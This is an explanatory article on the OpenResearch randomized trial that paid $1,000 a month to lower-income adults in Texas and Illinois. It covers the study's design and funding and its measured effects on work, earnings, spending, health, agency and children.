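# The OpenResearch unconditional cash study and what it implies for basic income in the age of AI

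## How the study was designed and who took part

The OpenResearch Unconditional Cash Study was a randomized trial of regular cash payments in the United States. From November 2020 through October 2023, two nonprofit organizations paid 1,000 lower-income adults in Texas and Illinois (the recipients) $1,000 a month, with no conditions on how they lived or what they bought. Another 2,000 people (the control group) got $50 a month. Researchers at OpenResearch, a small nonprofit in San Francisco, and at several universities compared the two groups to learn how the extra money affected work, spending, health and other outcomes.

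The study tested a guaranteed income, though the press often described it as a test of universal basic income. Both are regular cash payments with no conditions, but a universal basic income goes to everyone, while a guaranteed income goes to a selected group, usually people on low incomes. Elizabeth Rhodes, the research director at OpenResearch, said on a podcast that "technically, this is not a UBI," as Business Insider reported, because a real one would have no income or age requirement and would reach every person in a community. The thousand recipients, spread over 19 counties, were too few to change local wages, rents or taxes, so the study can't show how a payment to the whole population might affect them.

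Most welfare benefits shrink as earnings rise, so people who get them have two reasons to work less: they have more money, and an extra hour of work gains them less. The trial's $1,000 payment stayed the same whatever a recipient earned. This let Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) measure the income effect alone, meaning the change in how much people work because they have more money. They report it in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, a working paper revised in January 2026. Older American evidence on this effect was weak. The US government ran four experiments between 1968 and 1980 with a negative income tax, a payment that tops up low incomes and shrinks as earnings grow. *Design for “The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers”*, the plan for the new trial by Vivalt, Bartik and colleagues, lists nonrandom selection, uneven dropout and misreported income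 among the faults of those experiments.

### Origin, funding and independence

Sam Altman, now the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed the study in January 2016, when he was president of Y Combinator, a company that invests in startups. In *Basic Income*, Altman (2016) offered to fund a study that would give a group of Americans enough money to live on for five years. He was "fairly confident" that some national version would come as technology eliminated traditional jobs and created great new wealth, and he wanted data early. He wanted to know whether people with a secure income would "sit around and play video games" or create new things, and whether they would produce more economic value than they received. He considered the effect of a basic income on the cost of living important but left it outside the study's scope.

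More than 1,000 people applied to lead the work. Altman announced in *Moving Forward on Basic Income* (May 2016) that the job had gone to Rhodes, who had recently completed a doctorate in social work and political science. She would start with a pilot in Oakland, California, to practice paying people, drawing a random sample and collecting data. Her employer, YC Research, became OpenResearch in 2020 and is independent of Y Combinator, according to OpenResearch's *About us*. The plan had been shortened from five years to three by the time the main trial began.

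Published accounts of the study's funding differ. The Hustle's *What happened in Sam Altman’s basic income study* reports that Altman put up $14 million and raised another $46 million, for a total of $60 million. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO's basic income recipients spend more on food, rent* also reports $14 million from Altman, along with $15 million from the Twitter founder Jack Dorsey and $6.5 million from Sid Sijbrandij, a co-founder of the software company GitLab, and says $45 million was distributed. The University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study* reports almost $40 million in transfers, $24 million of it from OpenAI.

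Paying 1,000 people $1,000 a month and 2,000 people $50 a month for 36 months comes to $39.6 million, which supports the Toronto total. The Decoder's larger sum may include payments before November 2020 and fees for answering surveys. Neither of the other two accounts lists a gift from OpenAI, though DiFeliciantonio (2024) also reported in the San Francisco Chronicle that the company had helped fund the program. Resident's *Sam Altman Supports Universal Basic Income* (2024) reports that Rhodes also named the National Institutes of Health, the National Science Foundation and the Spencer Foundation as funders.

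It is unclear from tax filings who paid for what. OpenResearch's expenses from 2020 through 2023, as listed in ProPublica's *Open Research Lab Inc*, add up to about $17.9 million, so most of the cash probably reached participants without passing through its books. OpenResearch ended each of those years, while the trial was running, with liabilities near $15 million. According to Siviq, a site that republishes nonprofit filings, it owed its own officers or directors $14.9 million at the start of 2024 and nothing by the end of that year. Contributions in 2024 jumped to $18.2 million. The public filing does not include the donors' names or an explanation of how the debt ended.

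Rhodes told Hinchliffe and Abrams (2024), for *Meet the woman running Sam Altman's universal basic income study*, that Altman, who chaired OpenResearch at the time, had "given us total independence." He still sits on its three-person board, without pay. There is also other evidence of independence. The principal investigators hold posts at the universities of Toronto, Illinois, Michigan and California, and the University of Michigan's Survey Research Center carried out the main interviews. OpenResearch's advisers include a co-chair of the Economic Security Project, which campaigns for guaranteed income, and Michael Strain of the American Enterprise Institute. Strain would rather expand tax credits for people in work, he told Ludden (2024), for *As new tech threatens jobs, Silicon Valley promotes no-strings cash aid*. Two of the employment paper's six authors work for OpenResearch, but its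 main result, that recipients worked somewhat less than the control group, is not one that a sponsor of basic income would have wanted.

### Eligibility and recruitment

The trial covered ten counties in north central Texas, including the Dallas area, and nine in northern Illinois, including the Chicago area. Both sites included big cities, suburbs, smaller cities and rural areas. To qualify, a person had to be between 21 and 40 and live in a household whose 2019 income was no more than 300% of the federal poverty level, which rises with household size. The organizers excluded people whose household received Supplemental Security Income, people on Social Security Disability Insurance and people in publicly subsidized housing, because the payments could have made them lose their benefits. The study therefore provides little evidence about disabled adults on benefits. University of Chicago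 Urban Labs notes in *OpenResearch Unconditional Income Study (ORUS)* (2024) that the results also don't cover older adults or homeless people.

The team recruited 87% of participants by mail. Letters invited people to join a cash assistance program that would pay "$50 or more" a month, so nobody who ended up with $50 had been promised $1,000. About 69% of the letters went to people who looked eligible in a commercial database. The other 31% were sent without targeting, to reach eligible people whom the database had missed or misdescribed. Recipients who filled in a short online survey got a randomly chosen reward of up to $20. Another 12% of participants came through advertisements in Fresh EBT, an app for checking food stamp balances, and about 1% through Facebook and Instagram.

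The researchers drew the 3,000 participants at random from the eligible applicants, within quotas. At least 20% had to be non-Hispanic White, 20% Black and 20% Hispanic. At least 30% had to be below the poverty line and at least 30% between one and two times the line, with no more than 25% above twice the line. Compared with similar people in census survey data, the participants were slightly more likely to rent, to have a college degree and to be female. Vivalt and colleagues found the sample otherwise comparable on the traits they could observe, though people who answer a recruitment letter may differ in ways that census surveys don't measure.

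Average household income in the year before enrollment was about $29,900, so $12,000 a year equaled about 40% of it. At the start, 58% of participants had a job and 17% had a second one. The average household had three people, and about 57% of participants had children at home. A third lived with a partner, and about a fifth had a bachelor's degree. Participants had low incomes, but they were not all below the poverty line, and accounts that say they were are wrong.

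### Assignment and payments

Enrollment ran from October 2019 to October 2020, and all participants received $50 a month during that time. The researchers planned this long run-up because they expected most dropouts in the first few months and wanted to see who stopped answering before anyone knew who would get the larger sum. They then made the second random draw, which gave each participant a one in three chance of receiving $1,000 a month. To keep the groups alike, they drew within blocks of similar people and rejected any draw that left the groups too different on a wide range of starting characteristics. They put the few participants who knew each other or shared an address in the same group.

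After that draw, the control group kept receiving $50 a month. The payment gave these people, two-thirds of the participants, a reason to stay in touch for three years, and the trial would have lost its comparison group if they had dropped out. Because the control group was paid, the trial measures the effect of an extra $950 a month, not $1,000. Payments continued whether or not a person answered any surveys. The organizers told both groups that the money would last three years and reminded them repeatedly in the final year.

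The transfer could have been worth less than its face value to some families, because public programs may count cash as income and reduce benefits. Illinois passed a law, SB 1735, that protected participants' food stamps, cash welfare, child care assistance, Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and help with energy bills. In Texas, only Medicaid and energy assistance were protected. Texas benefits are less generous and harder to qualify for, so participants there had less to lose, but a Texan on food stamps could still have gained less from the payments than a similar person in Illinois. The payments counted as gifts for tax purposes, so recipients owed no income tax on them.

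The study overlapped with the pandemic by chance. Interviewers had been enrolling people in person for about five months when COVID-19 forced them to switch to the telephone in March 2020. Payments began that November, before vaccines were widely available. The comparison between the two groups remains fair because both lived through the same disruption, but $1,000 a month might have different effects in an ordinary year. In early 2021, recipients faced closed workplaces and the risk of infection, and federal relief checks were also arriving.

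### Measurement and analysis

Michigan's interviewers surveyed participants before the payments began, after about 18 months and again after about 30 months. They reached 97% of participants the second time and 96% the third, which is high for a three-year study. Response rates for recipients and the control group differed by 1.7% and then 3.2%. The researchers held the last interviews some months before the final payment so that participants would not already be adjusting to the end of the payments. Participants also received shorter online surveys every month.

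Survey answers depend on memory and candor, so the team also used other sources, most importantly administrative records of the quarterly earnings and employment data that employers report to state unemployment insurance agencies. These records miss some independent contractors and other irregular work, and they cover fewer participants than the surveys. Although 87.5% of participants agreed to let the researchers look them up, giving a full Social Security number was optional, and the researchers could match only 71% of those who agreed in Illinois and 73% in Texas. In total, they matched a little over 60% of the sample. Match rates were very similar in the treatment and control groups, which makes serious bias less likely, and Vivalt and colleagues report that their main findings hold up under a method that allows for selective gaps in the data.

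Participants recorded how they spent their time in 24-hour diaries on a phone app, normally for one random weekday and one random weekend day in a month, and were paid $5 a diary. The response gap between the groups was wider for the diaries, averaging 6%. The team also used college enrollment records and, with consent, credit reports, which show debts that people may forget or prefer not to mention.

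The basic calculation is a comparison of averages, with an adjustment for starting differences. For an outcome Y, such as weekly hours of work, and a participant i, the researchers estimate

Yᵢ = α + β·Treatedᵢ + γXᵢ + εᵢ

where Treated is 1 for recipients and 0 for the control group, X stands for characteristics from before the payments, and ε is everything left unexplained. The number of interest is β, the average difference that the larger payment made.

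With hundreds of survey questions, researchers could find a striking result by chance and report only that. To guard against this, the team pre-registered the study, filing their outcomes and methods in a public registry in advance, and their paper lists where they later departed from the plan. They also decided beforehand how to weight each year, so nobody could choose the weights to make a result look better. In the main interviews, the later round counts for 70% and the earlier one for 30%, so a person who worked 30 hours a week at the first and 40 at the second enters the analysis at 37. In the online surveys, the three years count for 20%, 30% and 50%. Weighting later years more heavily reduces the influence of the pandemic and gives slow effects time to appear. But a benefit that came early and faded counts for little in the pooled figures, so the year-by-year results are worth checking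 too.

As a last precaution, the researchers grouped related questions into indexes, such as one for job quality, and corrected for the number of comparisons. They did this because even if the money had no effect on 100 unrelated outcomes, about five would pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance by chance. An isolated finding on a single question deserves less trust than a shift in a whole index. OpenResearch's *Documentation* includes the questionnaires and analysis plans, and the organization has released three years of participants' survey data, so outsiders can check at least the survey part of the work.

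## What happened to paid work and earnings

Recipients worked and earned somewhat less than the control group. In the January 2026 revision of their paper, Vivalt and colleagues estimate that the money lowered recipients' own annual income, excluding the transfers, by about $1,800, or 5.4%, and their household income by about $3,200. The share of recipients who had a job was 4.1 percentage points lower than in the control group. Recipients also worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week than the control group, which averaged 30 hours, counting people without a job as working zero.

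All of these numbers are differences between two groups whose employment and income were both rising. The pandemic had pushed up unemployment when participants enrolled, and many of them later found work. According to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, a summary of the first results, the employment rate rose from 58% to 72% among recipients and from 59% to 74% in the control group. Excluding the transfers, recipients' income grew from about $21,400 to $36,300 by the third year, while the control group's grew from $21,200 to $38,200. Recipients' earnings therefore rose over the three years, but more slowly than the control group's.

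Participants' partners also worked less. A participant and partner together worked an average of 2.5 fewer hours a week, and partners account for about 1.2 of those hours. That average includes participants who had no partner, so the cut per actual partner was probably larger. This result is less certain than the one for participants, because the team had not planned the comparison in advance and it isn't statistically significant after their correction for the number of tests.

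Most of the reduction in work came from recipients having no job, rather than from employed recipients working fewer hours. Recipients with jobs worked about one hour a week less than the control group's average of 40. The reduction was also in main jobs, which suggests that giving up second jobs was not the main cause. One likely reason employed recipients cut their hours so little is that low-paid jobs offer little choice of hours. Before the payments began, 44% of participants with jobs said they would prefer to work either more or fewer hours.

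### Why the headline numbers changed

In the first version of the paper, released in July 2024, Vivalt and colleagues reported survey estimates of a $1,500 drop in individual income and a 2.0-point drop in employment. They said in a footnote that they were still waiting for administrative records from Illinois and Texas and would update the results when the records arrived. The survey estimates have hardly changed since, so the larger headline numbers come mainly from adding those records.

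| Effect on recipients | July 2024, surveys | January 2026, surveys | January 2026, administrative records | January 2026, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment rate (percentage points) | −2.0 | −2.3 | −6.6 | −4.1 |
| Own wages and salary (per year) | −$1,100 | −$1,300 | −$1,700 | −$1,600 |
| Own total income (per year) | −$1,500 | −$1,400 | not covered | −$1,800 |

The researchers planned in advance to prefer administrative records over survey answers where they could get them, so they did not switch sources after seeing which gave the bigger effect. They decided exactly how to combine the two sources later. The pooled figure uses records for people the team could match and survey answers for people who refused access to their records. It leaves out people who agreed but could not be matched.

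It is unclear why the two sources differ so much. Vivalt and colleagues found little sign in the surveys that recipients had moved into irregular work that employers don't report, which would have made them look unemployed in the records. They suggest that survey answers may be noisier, and that recipients may have overstated their employment because the payments seem to have made them value work more and think less of people who don't work.

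The pooled estimate of 4.1 points also depends heavily on about 370 people who refused access to their records and are counted using their survey answers. Without them, the estimate is 6.6 points. To lower it that much, the recipients among them must have reported employment at least as high as the control group's. It is safest to treat 4.1 as a middle estimate, with a plausible range of about 2 to 7 points.

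The $1,800 is less certain than the fall in employment. The team built it by adding small changes in self-employment, gig work and other income to the pooled estimate for wages. That wage estimate has a 95% confidence interval running from a loss of about $3,300 to a gain of about $150. The household figure needed a larger adjustment. Participants gave a single total for their household, and the gap on that question was $4,333. When they gave a single total for their own income, the gap was $2,396, well above the preferred $1,793. The researchers assumed that the household answers exaggerated the gap to the same degree and scaled them down:

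$4,333 × (1,793 ÷ 2,396) ≈ $3,200

Even so, the evidence that household income fell is strong. The unadjusted gap is more than four times its standard error, which measures how much an estimate is likely to vary by chance.

### Earnings lost per dollar and the cost to government

To compare this trial with others that paid different amounts, economists use the marginal propensity to earn, the change in earnings for each extra dollar of unearned income. The extra transfer of $950 a month comes to $11,400 a year. If recipients saved none of it, the calculation is:

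- own income: $1,800 ÷ $11,400 ≈ 16 cents less per dollar
- household income: $3,200 ÷ $11,400 ≈ 28 cents less per dollar

The result depends on how much people saved, because saved money has not yet had its full effect on work. The researchers consider a $5,000 rise in net worth over the three years the most their data could support. That would leave about $9,700 a year to spend and raise the two figures to about 18 and 33 cents. In the first version of the paper, they were at least 12 and 21 cents.

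A household that earns 28 cents less for each dollar it receives is still 72 cents better off, and its members have more free time. Economists assess whether such a program is good value for the government using the marginal value of public funds, which is the benefit to recipients divided by the net cost to the government, including lost tax revenue. Vivalt and colleagues estimate that the government would lose about 4 cents in tax for each dollar transferred. The loss is small, and mostly payroll tax, because people on low incomes pay little income tax. A dollar of benefit therefore costs about $1.04, for a value of 1 ÷ 1.04, or about 0.96. Other cash programs for low-income households have similar values.

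This ratio counts a dollar of cash as worth a dollar to the recipient, even one who uses it to work less. It leaves out any long-term effects on children, which could raise the ratio, and any damage to recipients' later careers, which could lower it. A value near one means that reduced work adds little to the program's cost, but it does not show whether the program is worth having.

### What people did with the time

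Recipients spent most of the freed time on leisure. Work fell by about 1.4 hours a week in both the phone diaries and the surveys. In the third year, recipients spent about 0.8 hours a week more than the control group on social leisure, 0.5 more on leisure alone and 0.7 more on housework and errands. They also slept about 0.9 hours less. The individual leisure estimates are imprecise, but together they make up the largest increase. The researchers could rule out even small increases in time spent on child care, exercise, job hunting or self-improvement.

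Recipients' average spell without a job was 0.8 months longer than the control group's 7.8 months. They were more likely to look for work, by 6 percentage points, and more likely to apply for a job, but they sent about 0.8 fewer applications in three months than the control group's 5.5. OpenResearch concluded that recipients had become more selective, which would fit the long-held hope among supporters of cash transfers that the money would let people hold out for better jobs. The revised paper is rightly more cautious, because recipients applied for much the same kinds of jobs as the control group and may simply have searched less hard.

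Recipients did not end up in better jobs. The researchers asked employed participants about 35 aspects of their work, including benefits, training, job security, discrimination and how their supervisors treated them. An index combining the answers didn't change, and the researchers could rule out an improvement of more than 0.022 standard deviations, which is tiny. Recipients' hourly pay averaged 13 cents less than the control group's $17.26, and the data rule out a gain of more than 58 cents.

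College degrees and business starts did not rise either. About 15% of the control group enrolled in a college program, and the recipients' rate was only about one point higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 30% of people in both groups had started or helped start a business, though recipients showed more interest in doing so. An increase in business starts of up to 2.5 points remains possible, and the estimate grew over the three years. The new businesses were small, such as printing T-shirts or running a vending machine bought for an apartment block.

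Before the results came out, the team asked researchers affiliated with the National Bureau of Economic Research to predict them, and 43 answered the questions on employment. Their median forecast was a modest drop in work, an extra dollar an hour in wages, a 2.9-point rise in college enrollment and less job searching. They were fairly close on work, though they underestimated the drop. Wages and enrollment did not increase, and job searching went up.

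OpenResearch describes a recipient it calls Lisa, who used the money to take a lower-paid job with better prospects and was earning close to six figures two years later. Another, Shawn, was working 72 hours a week when he enrolled and later took a break, during which he mostly played video games. Both stories illustrate what the money made possible, but cases like Lisa's were too few, or too evenly offset by others, to raise average earnings.

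### How the effect grew and then shrank

The employment gap widened as the payments went on. In the administrative records, it was about 4 percentage points after a year and a half and 7 after two and a half years. The wage gap widened from about $400 to $2,700 a year. The headline numbers partly reflect this growth because they give more weight to the later interviews, but they are smaller than the effect at the last interview.

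This pattern could mean that recipients were gradually losing touch with the job market, which would be a serious problem for a longer program. It could also mean that they needed time to arrange something else, such as a course of study, though education explains little of the drop. Recipients began to catch up toward the end of the trial, and in some quarters the gap was no longer statistically significant. They also took more steps to find work in the final year, probably because they knew the payments were about to stop. After the payments ended, the estimated gap in the records was smaller and no longer significant, but it did not return to zero.

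The late recovery is some reassurance that three years of payments did not shut people out of work. It is weaker evidence about the effects of a permanent payment, because recipients would have no end date to prepare for.

### The dispute over lost work and education

Skeptics of guaranteed income worry that it will make people dependent on further payments and weaken their job prospects. They can point out that recipients and their partners both worked less, and that better jobs, degrees or new businesses did not make up for this. They can also argue that the trial understates the problem with most existing American benefits, because those also reduce the reward for working.

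Supporters can reply that the effect was modest, since a drop of 1.3 hours a week is about 4% of the control group's average, and that people who choose more free time presumably value it. Vivalt and colleagues call the total reduction in work "fairly substantial" once other household members are included, but they also stress that recipients showed by their choices how much they valued time away from work.

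Some supporters argue that young adults exchanged work for education. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a Washington research institute that favors stronger income support, makes this case in *With Stronger Income Support, Young Adults Shifted Focus From Work to School*. It reports that recipients in their 20s worked 1.84 fewer hours a week than their peers in the control group but spent 1.08 more hours in higher education, which would offset more than half of the drop. It found no effect on employment among people aged 30 and over.

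The revised estimates weaken this argument. For participants under 30, the drop in work is now 2.15 hours a week and the rise in time at school is 0.58 hours, so education would offset only about a quarter of the lost work. Neither result is statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. Younger recipients were no more likely to have completed a degree, although three years may be too short for some courses. Among participants aged 30 and over, time at school fell by about half an hour a week, so it changed little in the sample as a whole.

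CBPP acknowledges some of these limits, noting that the people who worked less may not be the same people who studied more and that results like these can arise by chance. To support its reading, it cites Venti's 1984 analysis of earlier income experiments, in which payments raised school enrollment among people aged 16 to 21 by 8.8 percentage points and lowered employment by 12.6. That makes a trade-off between work and school more believable, but those participants were mostly of high school or early college age, and the OpenResearch trial recruited nobody under 21. It is reasonable to think that some young recipients worked less in order to study, but the claim that study made up for most of the lost work no longer fits the data.

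Other differences between groups are similarly uncertain. The drop in work looks larger among people without a bachelor's degree and among those whose household income was above the poverty line. It also looks larger in Texas, where the loss in wages in the administrative records was about $3,400 a year, compared with $900 in Illinois. But the researchers had not planned to compare the states, and the two wage estimates are so imprecise that chance alone could explain the gap. If the difference is real, Texas's lower cost of living, thinner safety net or faster job growth might explain it.

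### Lottery winners and other American pilots

Studies of lottery winners also measure the income effect, since a prize doesn't depend on earnings either. Vivalt and colleagues compare their results with Golosov and colleagues' study of American winners and Cesarini and colleagues' study of Swedish ones. For the comparison, they divide each transfer among the adults in a household, which raises the OpenResearch estimate from 16 to 27 cents of lost earnings per dollar. That is within the range of the lottery estimates, which are 27 cents for Sweden and 43 cents for the United States.

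The match depends on an assumption about saving. Lottery studies usually assume that winners spread a prize over the rest of their lives. If recipients in the trial had done the same, they would have saved about 90% of the money and spent only about $95 a month more than the control group. They spent much more than that, so the researchers treat the monthly payments as money for current use. People may think of a monthly payment as income and a large prize as wealth. Recipients were also younger and poorer than most lottery winners, and had more urgent uses for the money.

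Some results from other American cash programs look more favorable. Evaluators found no significant effect on employment in Chelsea Eats, which paid $400 a month for nine months in Massachusetts, or in Baby's First Years, which gives low-income mothers $333 a month and a comparison group $20. Jaroszewicz and colleagues, who studied single payments of $500 or $2,000, found no effect on employment and a small drop in earnings. Balakrishnan and colleagues found a moderate drop in income in the Compton Pledge, a California program that paid about $450 a month for two years.

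These results conflict less with the OpenResearch trial than they seem to. Smaller payments should have smaller effects, which are harder to detect. Baby's First Years reported no effect on mothers' employment, but when Vivalt and colleagues applied their own method to that study, they found a loss of 25 cents per dollar paid, close to the 27 cents in the OpenResearch trial.

A smaller trial might not have detected the drop in employment. The pooled estimate in the OpenResearch trial is a drop of 4.1 points with a standard error of 1.7 points, which is statistically significant. In a similar trial with a third as many people, the standard error would be about 2.9 points, and the same drop would count as "no significant effect." With survey data alone, the effect on employment would not have reached the usual 5% significance threshold even in the OpenResearch trial, so a pilot that cannot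 get employers' reports may miss a real drop.

Reviewers can reach opposite conclusions from the same pilots, depending on how they weight them. A review that counts each pilot equally will probably find that most had no significant effect on employment, while one that gives more weight to large trials with generous payments and administrative records is more likely to find a moderate drop. The second approach is better for judging a payment of $1,000 a month, because failing to detect an effect in a small pilot is weak evidence that there was none.

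## What happened to spending, health and people's choices

After the drop in earnings, recipients' households had about 72 cents of each extra dollar left to spend or save. They probably spent nearly all of it, though the surveys recorded less than half of that spending.

In the 2026 revision, Vivalt and colleagues estimate that recipients spent $284 more a month than the control group, which spent an average of $4,169. Nearly half of the increase, $133, went to things people use up quickly, such as food, utilities, transport and clothing. Another $44 went to education, health care and children, $41 to durable goods and car payments, and $32 to housing. The remaining $34 included gifts and loans to relatives.

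OpenResearch's *How Does Unconditional Cash Affect Spending?* (2024) breaks the increase down further, using an earlier total of $310 a month. Monthly spending rose by $67 on food, $52 on rent and $50 on transportation. Support for other people rose by $22 a month, which was 26% more than the control group gave. During the program, relatives borrowed from a recipient called Zelda, who had once borrowed from her sister-in-law after losing her electricity.

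The increase in spending also varied with income. People who started between one and two times the poverty line spent $427 a month more, while those above twice the line spent only $71 more, an increase that could be due to chance. The better-off recipients also gave up more earnings, so they seem to have used more of the money to take time off.

### The missing 44 cents

These changes leave 44 cents of each extra dollar unexplained, or roughly $415 of the $950 a month. Measured spending accounts for 30 cents and lower household earnings for 28 cents, while net worth fell by about 2 cents.

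The researchers think most of the missing money is spending that the surveys failed to capture. Part of the gap comes from their decision to cap the top 1% of answers at the 99th percentile, which keeps a few extreme answers from distorting the averages but also hides some large, unusual purchases. When they compared medians without this cap, the increase in spending was $341.

People also underreport their spending in surveys. The federal Consumer Expenditure Survey captures only about 73% of comparable spending in the national accounts. In *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets*, Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found that the control group's reported spending almost exactly matched that survey's figures for similar people, so the study's spending data probably have the same gaps.

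| Use of each extra dollar | As measured | Scaled up for usual underreporting | Same, if net worth rose by $5,000 | Same, if people spent all the missing money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 30¢ | 49¢ | 59¢ | 75¢ |
| Lower household earnings | 28¢ | 28¢ | 28¢ | 28¢ |
| Change in net worth | −2¢ | −2¢ | 15¢ | −2¢ |
| Unexplained | 44¢ | 25¢ | 0¢ | 0¢ |

*Some columns don't add up to exactly a dollar because of rounding.*

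Scaling up each category by its usual undercount still leaves 25 cents unexplained, which the last two columns allocate by assumption. In the latest version of their paper, Bartik and colleagues put spending at 38 to 50 cents per dollar on non-durable goods and services and 18 to 24 cents on longer-lasting goods, for a total of 56 to 74 cents. Their 2024 range was 65 to 81 cents. It has probably fallen because the estimated loss of household earnings has since grown from 22 to 28 cents.

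An even larger earnings loss would lower the range further. The unadjusted drop in household income, $4,333 a year, would offset 38 cents of each dollar and leave 10 cents less for spending.

### Savings, debt and financial health

Recipients did not build up wealth, although by the end each had received $34,200 more than a member of the control group. At the start, participants' median net worth was about zero, and 39% had less than $100 in savings. In the 2024 version of their paper, Bartik and colleagues estimated that recipients' financial assets rose by $1,000 to $2,300, mostly in bank accounts. Their debts, including mortgages, rose by about $1,800, with car loans accounting for around $800, though both debt estimates are imprecise. The researchers estimated that recipients' net worth was about $1,000 lower than the control group's, and could rule out a gain of more than $5,700.

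Credit scores rose by about 6 points, which is very little on a scale from 300 to 850. Recipients fell behind on loans and went bankrupt about as often as the control group. Their spending became steadier from month to month. They also rated their finances as healthier and felt better able to cope with a financial shock, but that advantage had faded by the third year.

A steady income can make a car loan affordable, so more debt isn't necessarily a bad sign. The debt becomes a problem if the loan outlasts the cash payments.

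### Physical and mental health

At the start of the study, 29% of participants had no health insurance and 27% had skipped care because of the cost. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found large improvements in stress, psychological distress and food security during the first year. The mental health gains had disappeared by the second year, and by the end of the program recipients were no better able to meet their food needs than the control group. Life satisfaction was higher among recipients in the first year, but by the end it was slightly, though not significantly, lower than in the control group.

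Over the whole trial, the researchers could rule out improvements larger than 0.03 standard deviations in mental health and 0.02 in self-reported physical health. Both limits are tiny compared with the spread of people's scores, which a standard deviation measures. The researchers would have expected physical health to improve by 0.08 standard deviations, based on how health varied with income in the control group.

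Visiting staff took blood samples from 1,206 participants to check blood sugar, cholesterol and inflammation, and also recorded weight and blood pressure. None of these measures improved significantly either, and the researchers could rule out a gain of more than about 0.01 standard deviations in the combined index.

The small number makes this evidence look stronger than it is. Funding came late, so the visits began in the last month of payments and continued for four months afterward. Only 58% of the people invited took part. The results for individual conditions are also too imprecise to rule out, for example, a drop of a quarter in the share of people with raised blood pressure. Participants were about 30 on average, so many illnesses that income might affect would not have appeared yet.

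Recipients used hospitals and emergency departments more, and they spent about $20 more a month on medical care. According to OpenResearch's *Unconditional Cash Study*, they were also over 10% more likely to get dental care in a given year. The increases in dental care and medical spending fall just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests.

It is unclear what the extra hospital care means. Within the control group, people with higher incomes used hospitals less, so the researchers would have expected recipients to use them less too. Recipients may have been getting treatment they had put off, which could improve their health later, but they did not report that care had become easier to get or afford.

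They were also 4.2 percentage points more likely to report a disability than the control group, 31% of whom reported one. Vivalt and colleagues suggest that more contact with doctors may have led to more diagnoses, or that some people who had stopped working came to think of themselves as disabled. The difference was no longer statistically significant at the last interview.

Recipients drank alcohol more often, but they reported about 20% less drinking that interfered with their responsibilities. Neither change is significant after correction.

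### Why the early gains faded

Recipients may have got used to the money. Psychologists call this the hedonic treadmill, in which satisfaction rises after good news and then drifts back toward its usual level. The timing fits, because well-being faded while the payments stayed the same. But Vivalt and colleagues also cite Lindqvist and colleagues, who found lasting gains in well-being among lottery winners. Adaptation is also a less natural explanation for food security, since having enough to eat depends less on a person's expectations than satisfaction does.

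The pandemic could explain both. The first year of payments ran from November 2020 through October 2021, when the extra money may have relieved unusually severe worries about work and food. Chelsea Eats, which paid families during almost the same months, also improved food security, while the two-year Compton Pledge had no significant effect on food security or mental health. These results fit the pandemic explanation but don't prove it, because Chelsea Eats ended before any gains had much time to fade. All recipients in the OpenResearch trial started at once, so the researchers can't separate the effect of time on the program from that of the pandemic receding.

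The approaching end of the payments does not explain the mental health results well, because those gains had disappeared by the second year, when recipients still had at least a year of payments to come. It better explains why recipients lost confidence about money. Bartik and colleagues suggest that recipients may have felt less secure as the end came closer, particularly if they had saved little. In the third year, recipients' estimated net worth was almost $3,000 below the control group's.

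Lower earnings may have contributed too. The wage gap widened, so the program added less to household income in the third year than in the first. But lower earnings can't be the whole explanation, because recipients' households still had thousands of dollars a year more than control households.

Adaptation and the pandemic are therefore the likeliest causes of the fading in mental health, but the trial can't show how much each contributed.

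### Agency: plans and outcomes

OpenResearch's own summaries emphasize agency. Its *Dream bigger. Do more. Consider more* (2024) defines agency as a person's ability and resources to think about, plan and pursue goals that match their values and desires. The evidence comes from separate questions about budgeting, planning, education and business.

Recipients were 5% more likely than the control group to have a budget and 8% more likely to plan for large expenses. They spent about 20 more minutes a month on their finances. Their stated desire to plan for the future rose, but only by 1.5% of the control group's average score. One recipient, Kendra, said she felt "more in control of my destiny" because the money came regularly enough to plan around.

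The effects on plans were clearer than the effects on what people did:

| Area | Plans and preparation | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 6 points more likely to plan further study by the end | No significant rise in college enrollment or degrees |
| Business | 5 points more likely to have a business idea in year three | No significant rise in business starts |
| Work | More likely to look for a job | Lower employment and no better jobs |
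| Moving | More interest in moving to a new job market | More moves, but not to measurably better job markets |

There are some possible exceptions. OpenResearch reports that the share of people in education or job training during the final year was 3.3 percentage points higher among recipients than in the control group. That measure is broader than college enrollment, and OpenResearch warns that most of its education results aren't statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. By the third year, Black recipients were 9 points more likely than Black members of the control group to have ever started or helped start a business, and female recipients were 5 points more likely than women in the control group. Those comparisons are exploratory and uncorrected, so another trial would need to confirm them.

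The clearest change in behavior was that recipients moved more. A little over 40% of the control group moved to a new home, and the rate was about 4 percentage points higher among recipients. The increase in moves between neighborhoods was similar. Recipients also moved to a different local job market more often, at a rate 1.8 points above the control group's 12%.

Krause, Rhodes and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children*, found little improvement in the neighborhoods or homes of families with children, apart from a modest increase in nearby schools and daycares. Vivalt and colleagues argue that moving still made people better off, because they chose to move.

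### Parents, children and political attitudes

More than 4,000 children lived in participants' households. Krause and colleagues found that recipients spent 12.6% more on items for children, such as clothes. An index of parenting quality, based on parents' own answers, rose by a modest 0.05 standard deviations, mainly because parents supervised their children more closely. Recipients were also somewhat less likely to report using physical punishment. The improvements were largest among parents who started below the poverty line.

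But recipients reported more stress and behavior problems in their children, especially girls and children aged 5 to 17. The researchers suggest that parents who watched their children more closely may have noticed more problems. This is a guess, but a plausible one, because supervision also increased most for older children.

School records show no consistent change in attendance, repeated grades or discipline. In Illinois, recipients' children had somewhat worse grades, though the difference was not significant after correction. The payments had no detectable effect on parents' reports of their children's health. Children in recipients' households were about 8% more likely to be up to date on their vaccinations, but this result narrowly missed significance after correction. Recipients were no more likely to have a new child, and the researchers could rule out an increase in births of more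 than about 15%.

The money also had no effect on political participation and little effect on political preferences, according to Vivalt and colleagues' summary of a companion paper led by David Broockman of the University of California, Berkeley. Recipients felt slightly warmer toward some politicians and toward both their own and other racial groups, perhaps because they were in a better mood.

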